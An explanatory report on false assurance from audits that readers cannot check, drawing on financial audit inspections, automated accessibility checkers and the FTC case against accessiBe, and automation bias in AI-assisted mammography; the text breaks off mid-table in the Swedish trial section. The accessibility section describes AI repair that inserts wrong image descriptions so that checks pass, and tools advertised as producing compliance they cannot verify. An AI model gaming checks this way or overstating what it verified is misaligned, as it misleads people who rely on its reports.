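# False assurance when non-experts rely on AI-generated audits they cannot check

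## What an audit promises and what false assurance is

An audit is a systematic examination of evidence that ends in a stated conclusion on which other people rely. Accountants audit company accounts, security specialists audit software, and health inspectors audit hospitals. The people who act on the conclusion usually lack the time, access or training to repeat the work, so they depend on the auditor having looked in the right places. AI systems have begun to write audit reports, compliance documents and safety assessments, and sometimes to carry out the examination too. This raises the risk of false assurance, in which a report gives a reader more confidence than the audit's ability to find problems justifies. False assurance existed before AI, but a language model can produce a long, professional-looking report in minutes whether or not anybody has examined anything, and a reader without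 expertise has few ways to tell.

### The parties and the conclusion

Every audit involves three parties. The audited party is responsible for what is being examined, as a company is for its accounts. The auditor gathers evidence about it and writes the report. The relying party, such as a bank considering a loan, acts on the report without having done the audit. The *2009 Auditing Handbook Glossary* (2009), part of the international standards for accountants, defines the same roles. A "practitioner" (the auditor) expresses a conclusion meant to raise the confidence of "intended users" (the relying parties) other than the "responsible party" (the audited party). The definition also requires criteria against which the practitioner measures the subject. Without criteria, the relying party has no standard for holding the auditor to a conclusion such as "the system is safe".

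Accountants offer this conclusion at two levels. An ordinary audit of financial statements gives reasonable assurance, and the auditor states the conclusion positively, for example that the accounts give a fair picture. For limited assurance, the auditor runs fewer tests or draws smaller samples and states the conclusion negatively, saying that nothing came to light to suggest that the accounts are wrong. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, points out in *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance* that practitioners apply the same threshold at both levels for how large an error must be to matter, and only the amount of checking differs. The risk of a missed error never falls to zero, so no auditor can offer absolute assurance.

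Limited assurance also covers a range. According to FRAS Canada's *What is the difference between reasonable and limited assurance?*, the lower end adds only slightly more than an inconsequential amount of confidence, and the upper end is just short of reasonable assurance. Practitioners therefore have to summarise their work in the report. Two limited-assurance reports with the same closing sentence can rest on very different amounts of work, and a reader has to understand the listed procedures to tell them apart. ICAEW's *Limited vs reasonable assurance* (2024) describes even the difference between limited and reasonable assurance as often poorly understood.

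In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. AAL-1 is a check of one system over a few weeks that relies heavily on the company's own statements. AAL-2 involves months of work with internal documents and staff interviews. AAL-3 is continuous oversight over years, and AAL-4 is verification strong enough to catch deliberate deception. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all such systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

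### Terms for the ways a report can fail

The two basic measures of any checker, including an audit, are its sensitivity, the share of real problems it finds, and its false-alarm rate, the share of problem-free items it wrongly flags. A smoke alarm that goes off in nine out of ten real fires has a sensitivity of 90%. If it also goes off on one in twenty evenings of harmless cooking, its false-alarm rate is 5%.

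Two other terms describe faults in the contents of a report. An omission is a problem or requirement that the report should mention but does not, as when a surveyor inspecting a house writes at length about the roof and the wiring but never mentions the damp in the cellar. A fabrication is a source, quotation or piece of evidence that does not exist, such as a boiler certificate that the surveyor cites but nobody ever issued. A suspicious buyer can ask to see the certificate, but nothing in the report would prompt them to ask about the damp.

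Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning from it, instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, a driver might reverse into a low post because the parking sensor did not beep. Relying on the absence of a warning matters most for readers of audits, because a clean report (one that finds no serious problem) is like a sensor that does not beep.

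The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, uses much the same vocabulary in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). It sorts faults in language-model output into fabrications (which it calls hallucinations), omissions, distortions of meaning, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. It also warns that automation bias can lead an auditor to make a poor decision when an AI agent waits for human approval.

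### What a clean report is worth

How much a clean report should reassure anyone depends on how common defects are and how often the audit is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of systems of some kind have a serious defect, and that an audit finds 60% of the defects and wrongly flags 10% of the sound systems. Out of 1,000 systems, the results are as follows.

| | Flagged | Clean report | Total |
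|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Sound | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Of the 750 systems with a clean report, 120 are defective, so the chance of a defect after a clean report is 0.12/0.75, or 16%. In general, with *p* for the share of defective systems, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the chance is

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

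The audit is of some use, since a clean report lowers the chance of a defect from 30% to 16%. But a reader who believes that the audit finds 95% of defects uses 0.95 instead of 0.60 and gets 0.015/0.645, or 2.3%. The gap between 2.3% and 16% is the false assurance. Across the 750 clean reports, the reader expects about 17 bad systems, but there are 120. This can happen even if every report is accurate, because a defect may pass the tests that the auditor really ran.

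Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to zero would lower the chance of a defect after a clean report only from 16% to about 15%. Yet audited parties complain about false alarms, while nobody complains about a missed defect until it does damage. An auditor who responds to complaints will therefore tend to fix false alarms, the errors that matter least to someone holding a clean report.

The chance that a system is defective despite a clean report depends heavily on the starting share of defects. If only 5% of the systems were defective, the same mediocre audit would leave that chance at 2.3%, the figure the overconfident reader computed. A run of clean reports with few failures afterwards is therefore weak evidence that the audit is any good, because there may have been little to find. Measuring the audit's sensitivity requires ground truth, the correct answer from a source independent of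 the report, for the systems that passed as well as for those that did not.

### What a reader without expertise can see

Lay readers can see a report's form, length and confidence, but they mostly cannot tell how much the audit covered or whether its findings are correct. In the sample conclusion Brundage and colleagues give for their lowest level, an auditor reports, after three weeks of testing, "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". A lay reader learns that somebody tested for three weeks and found nothing. A specialist also knows what such an audit could not have detected: abilities that only skilled prompting brings out, systems the company did not disclose, and any intentional concealment. Publishing more detail would give the lay reader only limited help because, as Brundage and colleagues argue, much of the relevant detail is legitimately confidential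 and takes expertise to interpret.

Trained people also misjudge what an AI tool's output covers. The FRC describes an auditor who uses an AI tool to find and summarise any leases in a set of contracts. The output is correct, but the auditor mistakes it for a summary of the contracts as a whole and so never looks for other obligations that belong in the accounts.

When people wrote every report, length and polish were at least weak evidence of effort, but language models can now produce both with little human work. The FRC cautions that their output can sound coherent while distorting the meaning of its material. A non-expert can still look up a cited source, redo a sum, check which version of a system the auditor examined, and read the stated limits of the work. These checks can expose a fabrication but seldom an omission. Research on scalable oversight aims to give judges who lack expertise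 better ways to evaluate such work.

An honest disclaimer is also not enough, because it can warn readers of possible errors without telling them where the errors are. For example, the web version of the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) of automated audit tools carries a notice that an AI tool converted the text from the original PDF and that no human verified the conversion.

### How often expert audits fail

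An AI-written audit is fairly compared with the expert review that would otherwise have taken place, including the errors that review would have missed. The FRC applies this comparison to audit risk, which is roughly the chance that an auditor approves accounts containing a serious error. It accepts that a firm may tolerate a higher risk of faulty output from an AI tool if the expected audit risk is still lower than under the alternative procedures. Where no expert would have reviewed the work, even the mediocre audit in the example above is an improvement, as long as its readers believe the figure from that example is 16% and not 2.3%.

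Financial auditing offers the best public record of how experts perform, because regulators inspect samples of finished audits. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress established, does this in the United States. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had not obtained enough appropriate evidence to support the opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that the rate for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) was 8% in the latest results, from August 2026, down from 20% a year earlier and 26% the year before that. Two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry body, put the average across all six firms and 312 audits at 13%.

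Inspection results elsewhere are mostly worse. Regulators in 52 jurisdictions found at least one fault in 35% of the audits they inspected, up from 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Global audit regulators report slight rise in inspection findings in 2025 survey*. The PCAOB found faults in 66% of the audits of American brokerage firms it inspected, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). In the UK, 21% of the 116 inspected audits in the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) needed more than limited improvements, and three needed significant ones.

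These rates don't measure how often audits in general fail. PCAOB inspectors choose audits largely by risk, which probably raises the rates. However, the FRC added a sample of lower-risk audits at the six largest UK firms this year and found no significant difference in quality. More importantly, an audit is deficient when it has too little evidence to support it, and the accounts may still be right. The Center for Audit Quality counted one restatement, a formal correction of published accounts, among the firms' inspected audits. None of these statistics includes the share of serious errors that human auditors miss, which is needed to compare sensitivity.

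There is also some doubt about the 8%. George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's Office of General Counsel, explains why in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. Kramer calculates that the rate would have been about 17% if the trend since 2022 had continued. At EY it fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5%. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and talent. Kramer suspects that the regulator became lax after the government replaced most of its board and cut its budget, but concedes that this is speculation, because the law keeps the inspection process confidential. Like anyone relying on a clean report, the public can see that inspectors found fewer problems but not how hard they looked. The 8% is best treated as the favourable end of the human baseline.

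### AI in audit work, and whether anyone measures its effect

Audit firms are adopting AI quickly, though from a low base. The FRC reports that by July 2026 some UK firms were using generative AI (systems that produce text and other content) to perform audit procedures and write audit documentation, but inspectors had seen only limited use of it on actual audits over the past year. Older kinds of AI, which score transactions for risk or match documents to accounting entries, were increasingly common. The FRC expects AI agents, which carry out a series of tasks with some autonomy, to follow soon. Surveys that use looser definitions give higher numbers. In a survey of more than 1,000 audit and accounting professionals, sponsored by a software vendor, 66% said that AI was part of their firm's strategy, in wide use in some functions or in pilot projects, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Audit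 firms embed AI while tightening validation controls* (2026).

The FRC's 2025 review of automated tools, both with and without AI, at the six largest UK audit firms found that none formally monitored how the tools affected audit quality. After releasing a tool, the firms mainly counted how many teams used the more popular ones, typically for licensing purposes. All six tested a tool before release to confirm that it worked as intended, but only two recorded its limitations on the form that certified it for use. The firms gave these answers in the second quarter of 2024, when their generative AI amounted to chatbots and similar aids, so practice may have changed since.

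The available evidence that AI improves audits consists largely of impressions. Half of the finance executives in a survey covered by Bloomberg Law's *Finance Executives Set High Bar as Outside Auditors Turn to AI* (2026) said that AI had improved their latest audit. These executives are the auditors' clients, and clients can notice a faster or better-presented audit far more easily than an error the auditor missed. The FRC now plans to review how the largest firms govern, control and monitor generative AI in their audits.

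## Automated accessibility tools and websites sold as compliant

Many blind people use the web through a screen reader, software that turns a page into speech, and some people with limited movement use a keyboard because they cannot use a mouse. A website works for them only if its developers have built it to support screen readers and keyboards. Owners of small websites can rarely judge whether theirs does, and software companies offer them automated tools such as checkers and overlays. A checker scans a page and lists the barriers it finds. An overlay is a plug-in that tries to correct barriers while a visitor views the page, without rewriting the site itself. Tests of accessibility checkers measure the share of problems missed, which inspections of financial audits do not.

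### What the standard requires

The main international standard is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains. Its requirements, called success criteria, fall into three levels: A, AA and AAA. Laws and policies commonly require level AA, which includes everything at level A. A website conforms only if all its elements meet all the criteria that apply to them. *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (Mishra, Karthik and colleagues, 2026) counts 50 criteria at levels A and AA in version 2.1.

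A program can check some of this by reading the page's code. One criterion requires each informative image to have a text description that screen readers can read aloud. A missing description is easy to detect, but a fixed rule can wrongly flag decorative images, for which developers correctly leave the description empty. Judging whether a description is right requires knowing what the image shows and why it is there. Other criteria concern behaviour, such as whether a keyboard user can open and exit a menu, and testing them requires operating the page.

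A program can therefore often test only part of a criterion. A tool that looks for missing descriptions, for example, covers part of the image criterion, and a site can pass that part and still fail the criterion. *InterA11y* (Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Fischer, Lundell and Gamalielsson in which widely used checkers together covered only one sixth of WCAG's criteria. Full conformance would not guarantee access either, since Mishra and colleagues cite research in which blind users ran into problems that the guidelines do not cover.

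### How many barriers the checkers find

In 2017 the accessibility team at the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) tested 10 automated tools on a web page it had built with 143 deliberate barriers in 19 categories, so it could count how many each tool missed. The team's blog post, *What we found when we tested tools on the world’s least-accessible webpage* (2017), reports that the best tool, Tenon, found 37% of the barriers and Google Developer Tools found 17%. Asqatasun reached 41% if its prompts for a manual check also count. All ten tools missed the same 42 barriers (29%), including links distinguished from other text only by colour. GDS later repeated the test with 142 barriers and 13 tools. *How do automated accessibility checkers compare?* (2018) reports that the best tool found 40% and the worst 13%.

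These percentages depend on which barriers the team chose to plant. In a comment under the post, Wilco Fiers, who helped lead a W3C task force on accessibility testing, objected that nobody designs checkers for a page so full of failures. Another commenter, Steve Green, thought the results made the tools look better than they are, because the page had no date pickers, carousels or other complex components, which tools handle poorly. Fiers also said that the fewer false alarms a checker's makers allow, the more real barriers it misses.

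Two studies from the autumn of 2026 tested newer, AI-based checkers on real pages. Mishra and colleagues used expert audits of 11 scholarly platforms to draw up 250 pairs, each made up of a page and an accessibility criterion. The experts had recorded a problem in 78 of them. Mishra and colleagues compared axe-core, which applies fixed rules, with AI agents that could operate the page and each had instructions for a single criterion.

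| Requirement | Cases in the expert audits | Found by axe-core | Found by AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software can identify each control and its state | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| The code conveys structure, such as table headers | 17 | 8 | 14 |
| Images have suitable descriptions | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Everything works from the keyboard | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Keyboard users move through the page in a sensible order | 7 | 0 | 6 |
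| All criteria, including those not listed above | 78 | 28 | 67 |

The rule-based checker, axe-core, had a sensitivity of 36%, and the agents 86%. More than half of axe-core's findings fell under a single criterion. On the home page of the textbook publisher OpenStax, the rule-based image checks found no violations. The agent examined the images and reported that several informative ones had empty descriptions. The experts also recorded an image problem on that page, though not necessarily with the same images.

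The agents raised more apparent false alarms than axe-core. The expert audits did not list 53 of the agents' 120 reported problems, compared with 3 of axe-core's 31. But experts can miss problems, and Mishra and colleagues marked 27 of the 53 as possibly real. Nobody has independently checked those 27. The expert audits are therefore more reliable as evidence that a problem exists than as evidence that a page has none.

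Zhong and colleagues collected 197 elements from 54 real web pages, had accessibility experts label them, and tested ten criteria that often need manual or interactive checks. Their AI system, InterA11y, found 79.0% of the errors, while the best earlier checker built on a language model found 44.4%. About 93% of the errors InterA11y reported were real. It caught nearly all the faulty image descriptions and unclear links, but only 52.7% of the errors in keyboard use and 50% of those in cues and feedback, such as error messages. A program can now judge whether a description fits its picture, which used to be the standard example of a task for people, but a clean report from InterA11y is still weak evidence that a customer can get through a form with the keyboard.

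### What accessiBe promised and what the FTC alleged

accessiBe has sold an overlay called accessWidget since 2019. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint*, which accused the company of deceptive advertising, accessiBe told buyers that one line of code would make a website meet 30% of the requirements in the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) immediately. It also told them that an AI process would handle the other 70% within 48 hours and rescan the site every 24 hours. Together, these claims covered all of WCAG, including the requirements that call for judgement. Most subscribers paid $490 a year.

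The FTC alleged that manual testing had revealed serious barriers on websites that used accessiBe's tool. On one site, a screen reader would have described a picture of filet mignon as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate". Another site presented a five-star rating as a "previous" button. Some reservation forms trapped keyboard users, who could not move from one month to the next. The FTC also alleged that accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly all the websites they tested by hand.

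The FTC's complaint gives examples but no error rate, so it does not show how many of the tool's customers had inaccessible websites. The FTC did not need a rate, because advertising can be deceptive if the seller lacks evidence for it. No court tested the allegations, because accessiBe settled without admitting or denying them.

The FTC accepted the settlement with accessiBe 5–0 in January 2025 and approved the final order 3–0 that April. In the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million, which the FTC may use for refunds. The company may no longer claim that an automated product can make any website conform to WCAG, or keep it conforming, unless it has reliable evidence from tests that qualified people conducted using methods accepted in their profession. It must also disclose its ties to reviewers and tell buyers before they pay that the tool does not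 correct pages on other companies' domains, such as an outside booking service, unless those domains also use it. The order runs for 20 years, according to Mondaq's *Federal Trade Commission Orders accessiBe to Pay $1M for Misleading Claims*.

In its *FTC Settlement Statement*, accessiBe strongly disagreed with the allegations. It said that the FTC's review had focused on 2019 to 2022, and that internal reviews and an outside expert had indicated that the allegations rested largely on outdated information and flawed testing. It also said that the FTC had not disputed its ability to make sites comply with the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the law behind most American lawsuits over inaccessible websites. That is correct, because the complaint concerns WCAG. But the statement does not name the expert or give any test results. It also mentions tens of thousands of satisfied customers,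 but their satisfaction is weak evidence because a customer can be satisfied with a tool whose failures affect only visitors with disabilities.

### The buyer's position

One of those customers was Tribeca Skin Center, a small dermatology practice in New York City. It bought a year's subscription for $490 in August 2022 and renewed it a year later, according to the Law Office of Lainey Feingold (2024), a disability-rights practice. In January 2024 a plaintiff filed a class action over Tribeca's website, and that June Tribeca sued accessiBe.

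A business like this buys the tool because it cannot assess accessibility itself, so it also cannot tell whether the tool has worked. Sighted staff who use a mouse will not encounter a wrong image description or a keyboard trap on their own website. Some of the errors would be obvious to any owner who encountered them. A restaurant owner would recognize that a steak had been wrongly described as bread, but the description does not appear on the screen, so the owner has to know that it exists and ask to hear it. Anyone can also try to book a table using only the keyboard, but a promise of automatic compliance takes away the reason to do so.

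A buyer who looked for second opinions on accessiBe could have found several favourable reviews that repeated the seller's own claims. The FTC alleged that accessiBe paid for reviews that looked independent, including $1,900 for one on the site Webdesigner Depot, and hired a marketing company to push criticism down in Google's search results.

Two other businesses, Dillon Music and Safe Life Defense, joined Tribeca's case. An article on the litigation, *Two SDNY Decisions in One Week Show Courts Are Done Messing around* (2026), reports that all three installed the tool, were sued over accessibility, and then asked accessiBe for the legal support it had promised. They received an audit report stating that the site was compliant, an assurance that the lawsuit was invalid, and a referral to lawyers whom they would have to pay themselves. The audit came from the company whose product was in question,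 and the businesses could judge it no better than they could the original promise.

In March 2026 a federal judge dismissed most of the businesses' claims against accessiBe but let the claim for breach of contract go ahead. The company's terms limited its liability to six months of fees or $50, whichever was more. The judge held that such a limit does not protect a company from liability for gross negligence, and that the allegation about accessiBe's own testers made gross negligence plausible. The businesses have not yet proved it. In a similar case, the florist BloomsyBox sued another overlay company, UserWay, after a blind person sued the florist. In February 2026 a court report recommended that key parts of that case continue, according to the Law Office of Lainey Feingold (2025).

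Counts of such lawsuits vary by source. The *ADA Accessibility Lawsuit Tracker* (2026) from UsableNet, which sells accessibility services, lists 444 accessibility lawsuits for March 2026 and 114 defendants using a third-party widget. For 2025, *2025 Website Accessibility Lawsuit Recap* counts 1,432 website lawsuits, with an overlay on 37% of the sites, while UsableNet's *2025 Year-End Digital Accessibility Lawsuit Report* (2025) covers more than 5,000 cases, including some about mobile apps and video. These figures show that an overlay does not prevent lawsuits, but not whether it makes one more or less likely. Determining that would require knowing how common overlays are among comparable websites that have not been sued.

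A lawsuit is also weak evidence that a website is inaccessible, since some law firms file near-identical complaints against many businesses. accessiBe says that no customer has lost a court case because accessWidget failed to meet accessibility standards. accessiBe's *A court’s landmark ruling affirmed accessWidget’s role in advancing accessibility* describes a case that a court dismissed after the defendant cited the tool among its improvements. But a customer who pays to settle has not lost in court, so accessiBe's claim could be true even if the tool's failures had led many customers to pay expensive settlements.

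The article on the two rulings also describes the case of Moscot, an eyewear company that had worked with an accessibility consultancy since 2023. When a blind plaintiff sued, the consultants investigated every barrier in the complaint and reported that none prevented a screen-reader user from buying the sunglasses. The plaintiff offered no evidence in reply, and the judge dismissed the case. Moscot was paying the consultants, but they had at least examined the specific problems the plaintiff alleged.

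### How a partial score becomes a claim of compliance

A checker's score is the share of its own tests that a website passes, but readers easily mistake it for the share of the standard that the website meets. In April 2025, an automated scan by Silktide (2025) rated Get Into Teaching, a UK government website, "98% Excellent". The results page gave scores of 99.6% for level A and 99.3% for level AA and described them as measuring compliance with WCAG. The website may well be very accessible, but an automated scan cannot show whether it meets requirements that the scan does not test. A speaker in Conffab's *A false sense of accessibility* points out that Google's Lighthouse tool shows a green score of 100 when it finds no issues, with a note further down that manual tests remain.

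The accessibility specialist Roselli (2023) writes in *Comparing Manual and Free Automated WCAG Reviews* that only overlay vendors say their tools can test all of WCAG. Roselli worries that too many managers run a free checker and stop there. The UK Department for Education's guidance for digital teams, *Tools and testing*, also warns that such tools can "give false assurance".

The gap can widen as a website improves. If the owner of the GDS test page had repaired everything Tenon found, about 53 of the 143 barriers, the next scan would have come back clean with the roughly 90 barriers Tenon had missed still in place. Tenon's sensitivity to the barriers on the page would have fallen to zero. The better score would have accurately reflected the repairs but given no evidence about the rest of the page.

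Mishra and colleagues' data show the same gap. They let one AI checker answer "undetermined", and it did so in 92 of the 250 cases, including 27 in which the experts had found a problem. It found 46 of the 51 problems (90%) in the cases it decided, but 46 of the 78 problems (59%) across all cases. A buyer who sees only the first percentage cannot work out the second.

Automated repair can turn a visible error into a silent defect, one that automated checks no longer catch. If a tool fills in a missing image description with a wrong one, a check for missing descriptions now passes. A blind visitor who would have known that the description was missing now hears a false one. Some research on AI repair risks overlooking the same problem. *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (2026) describes how AccessGuru's developers measured the system's repairs with an automated checker and reported violation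 scores up to 84% lower. Wherever such a checker tests only whether a description is present, a wrong description improves the score as much as a right one.

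## Breast-screening software measured against later cancers

Breast-screening programmes can count many of the cancers they miss, because these later cause symptoms, whereas a website owner may never learn which barriers an automated checker missed. Breast screening also has almost thirty years of experience with software that reads mammograms. Radiologists first used the software alongside their own reading, and large studies found no benefit. More recently, in a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, software replaced part of the radiologists' work, and the results were at least as good as before.

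### How screening programmes learn what they missed

Screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray examination that usually takes two views of each breast. A trained reader, normally a radiologist, either clears the woman or recalls her for further tests, and a biopsy can then show whether a suspicious area is cancer. In many programmes two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that a consensus meeting or an arbitrator may also be needed. Two readers detect more small cancers than one, according to *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). But experienced breast radiologists are scarce, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that double reading is difficult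 to sustain in several countries.

The main check on whether readers were right to clear women is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled round. In Sweden, rounds are one and a half to two years apart for most women, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. A programme's sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers.

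An interval cancer is not always a reader's mistake. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, studied 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme. When radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms, they saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and nothing in the other 82. Dense tissue may have hidden some of those 82 cancers, and others may have started growing after the screening. Interval-cancer counts also leave out slow-growing cancers that one screening round misses and the next finds. These flaws in the count matter less when researchers compare two similar groups of women, because they affect both groups.

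Even two expert readers miss many cancers by this measure. The German programme, which uses double reading, found only 69.9–71.7% of cancers at screening between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms in 1998. A CAD program marks areas that might be abnormal, and the person reading the mammogram decides whether they matter. One program, R2 ImageChecker, marked about 90% of cancers but placed an average of two marks on each case, according to an evaluation cited in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004).

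Alberdi and colleagues studied what readers do when such a program fails. They assembled 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, and deliberately included many cancers that ImageChecker had missed. Twenty British readers, who all knew the program from an earlier trial, judged the cases with its marks. Their results were unexpectedly poor, so the researchers gave the same cases, without marks, to 19 other readers with similar experience. The table shows how often each group recalled the women with cancer.

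| What the program had done | Recalled by readers with CAD | Recalled by readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas (11 cases) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cases) | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 cancers | 52% | 68% |

The gap was widest for cancers without any mark. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have searched unmarked images less carefully, or may have noticed something odd and dismissed it because the program had not marked it. Either way, the readers treated the absence of a mark as evidence of health, which the program's designers had never intended.

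The researchers had not originally planned the second group, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random, and the groups may have differed. The readers with CAD also recalled fewer of the cancers that the program had marked correctly, although that 9-point gap could be due to chance. They raised somewhat fewer false alarms (10% against 14%), so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If that reluctance caused the 9-point gap and had the same effect on unmarked cancers, about 16 points of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers could be due to the missing marks. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram, but excluding them still left a clear gap on the unmarked ones (33% against 54%).

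The program missed two thirds of the cancers in this set, roughly twice the share in the earlier trial. Yet four of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire thought it had missed the same proportion as before. Five found its marks more useful than before, because fewer of them were distracting.

In that earlier trial, CAD made no significant difference to readers' average performance, but Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, found that CAD helped weaker readers and hindered stronger ones.

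### Computer-aided detection in everyday use

American clinics adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) before anyone had established that it helped their patients. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, put the cost of CAD at more than $400 million a year.

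In an early study of 222,135 women screened at 43 facilities in three US states from 1998 to 2002, radiologists were less accurate overall with computer-aided detection (CAD). At the seven facilities that introduced CAD, the false-alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 12.8% and biopsies increased by 20%, while radiologists still found about 4.2 cancers per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, too few to rule out chance. After adjustment for differences between patients, radiologists and facilities, radiologists given one mammogram with cancer and one without would have identified the one with cancer about 87% of the time with CAD and 92% without it.

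Lehman and colleagues made a larger comparison, of 495,818 digital mammography examinations read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. They linked the examinations to cancer registries and followed each woman for a year or until her next screening. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations with or without CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and the false-alarm rate was 8.4% with CAD and 8.6% without. Neither difference was statistically significant.

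The 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without CAD had a sensitivity of 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. This difference was significant and fits what Alberdi and colleagues saw in their experiment, but Lehman and colleagues advise caution because it comes from a subgroup. Radiologists may also have used CAD more often for difficult mammograms.

Individual radiologists could hardly have discovered this from their own work. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, on the most optimistic view, CAD would have revealed one otherwise missed cancer per 1,000 women, among 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. It took registries covering hundreds of thousands of women to show that CAD did not produce the expected gain.

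### Wrong advice from newer AI

Newer AI programs also rate how suspicious a finding or a whole examination is. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how radiologists perform when some of these ratings are deliberately wrong. Inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists read mammograms alongside a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. Imaging Technology News (2023) reported that wrong suggestions impaired performance at every level of experience, though very experienced readers were affected less than inexperienced ones. The experiment included no reading without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging points out, so it shows how much readers depended on the suggestions but not how they would have performed alone.

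An experiment by Pesapane and colleagues found the same pattern. The least experienced radiologists followed wrong advice in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*. Heatmaps highlighting the areas behind the AI's rating roughly halved the overall rate, to 17.8%. But in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane warns that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing, and he advises radiologists to form their own reading before opening the AI's. Alberdi and colleagues had given their readers much the same instruction, but the readers still missed most of the unmarked cancers.

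Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, compared the same people with and without AI. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI program. For the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. For 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, they correctly cleared 21% unaided and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers want software makers to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks by themselves.

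Eye-tracking showed that readers fixated slightly less often on the cancers the AI had missed, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. Pesapane concludes that their visual search narrowed. A change this small seems unlikely to explain a 32-point fall, so the readers probably also looked at some of the cancers and decided against a recall. The study is small, every reader worked without AI first, and the researchers chose a set of cases with many AI errors, including 14 missed cancers out of 40.

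The harm in practice depends on how often the AI misses a cancer. Suppose readers lose 32 points of sensitivity on every cancer it misses. If it misses 30% of cancers, roughly as CAD did in the earlier British trial, this lowers overall sensitivity by 9.6 points, and readers must gain about 14 points on the other 70% to make up for it. If it misses 10%, the loss is 3.2 points, and a gain of less than 4 points on the rest is enough. More accurate software can therefore improve the overall result even if readers rely on it just as heavily. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI while spending less time on the parts of the breast that did not look suspicious.

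### The Swedish MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested AI in a working screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious findings, according to Lund University.

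The first results measured cancer detection and reading workload. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of 80,033 women, which showed only that detection had not declined. In the full trial, radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers and did 44% less reading, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. That reduction implies that nearly nine in ten women had one reader instead of two.

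The interval cancers took longer to count. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the count in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
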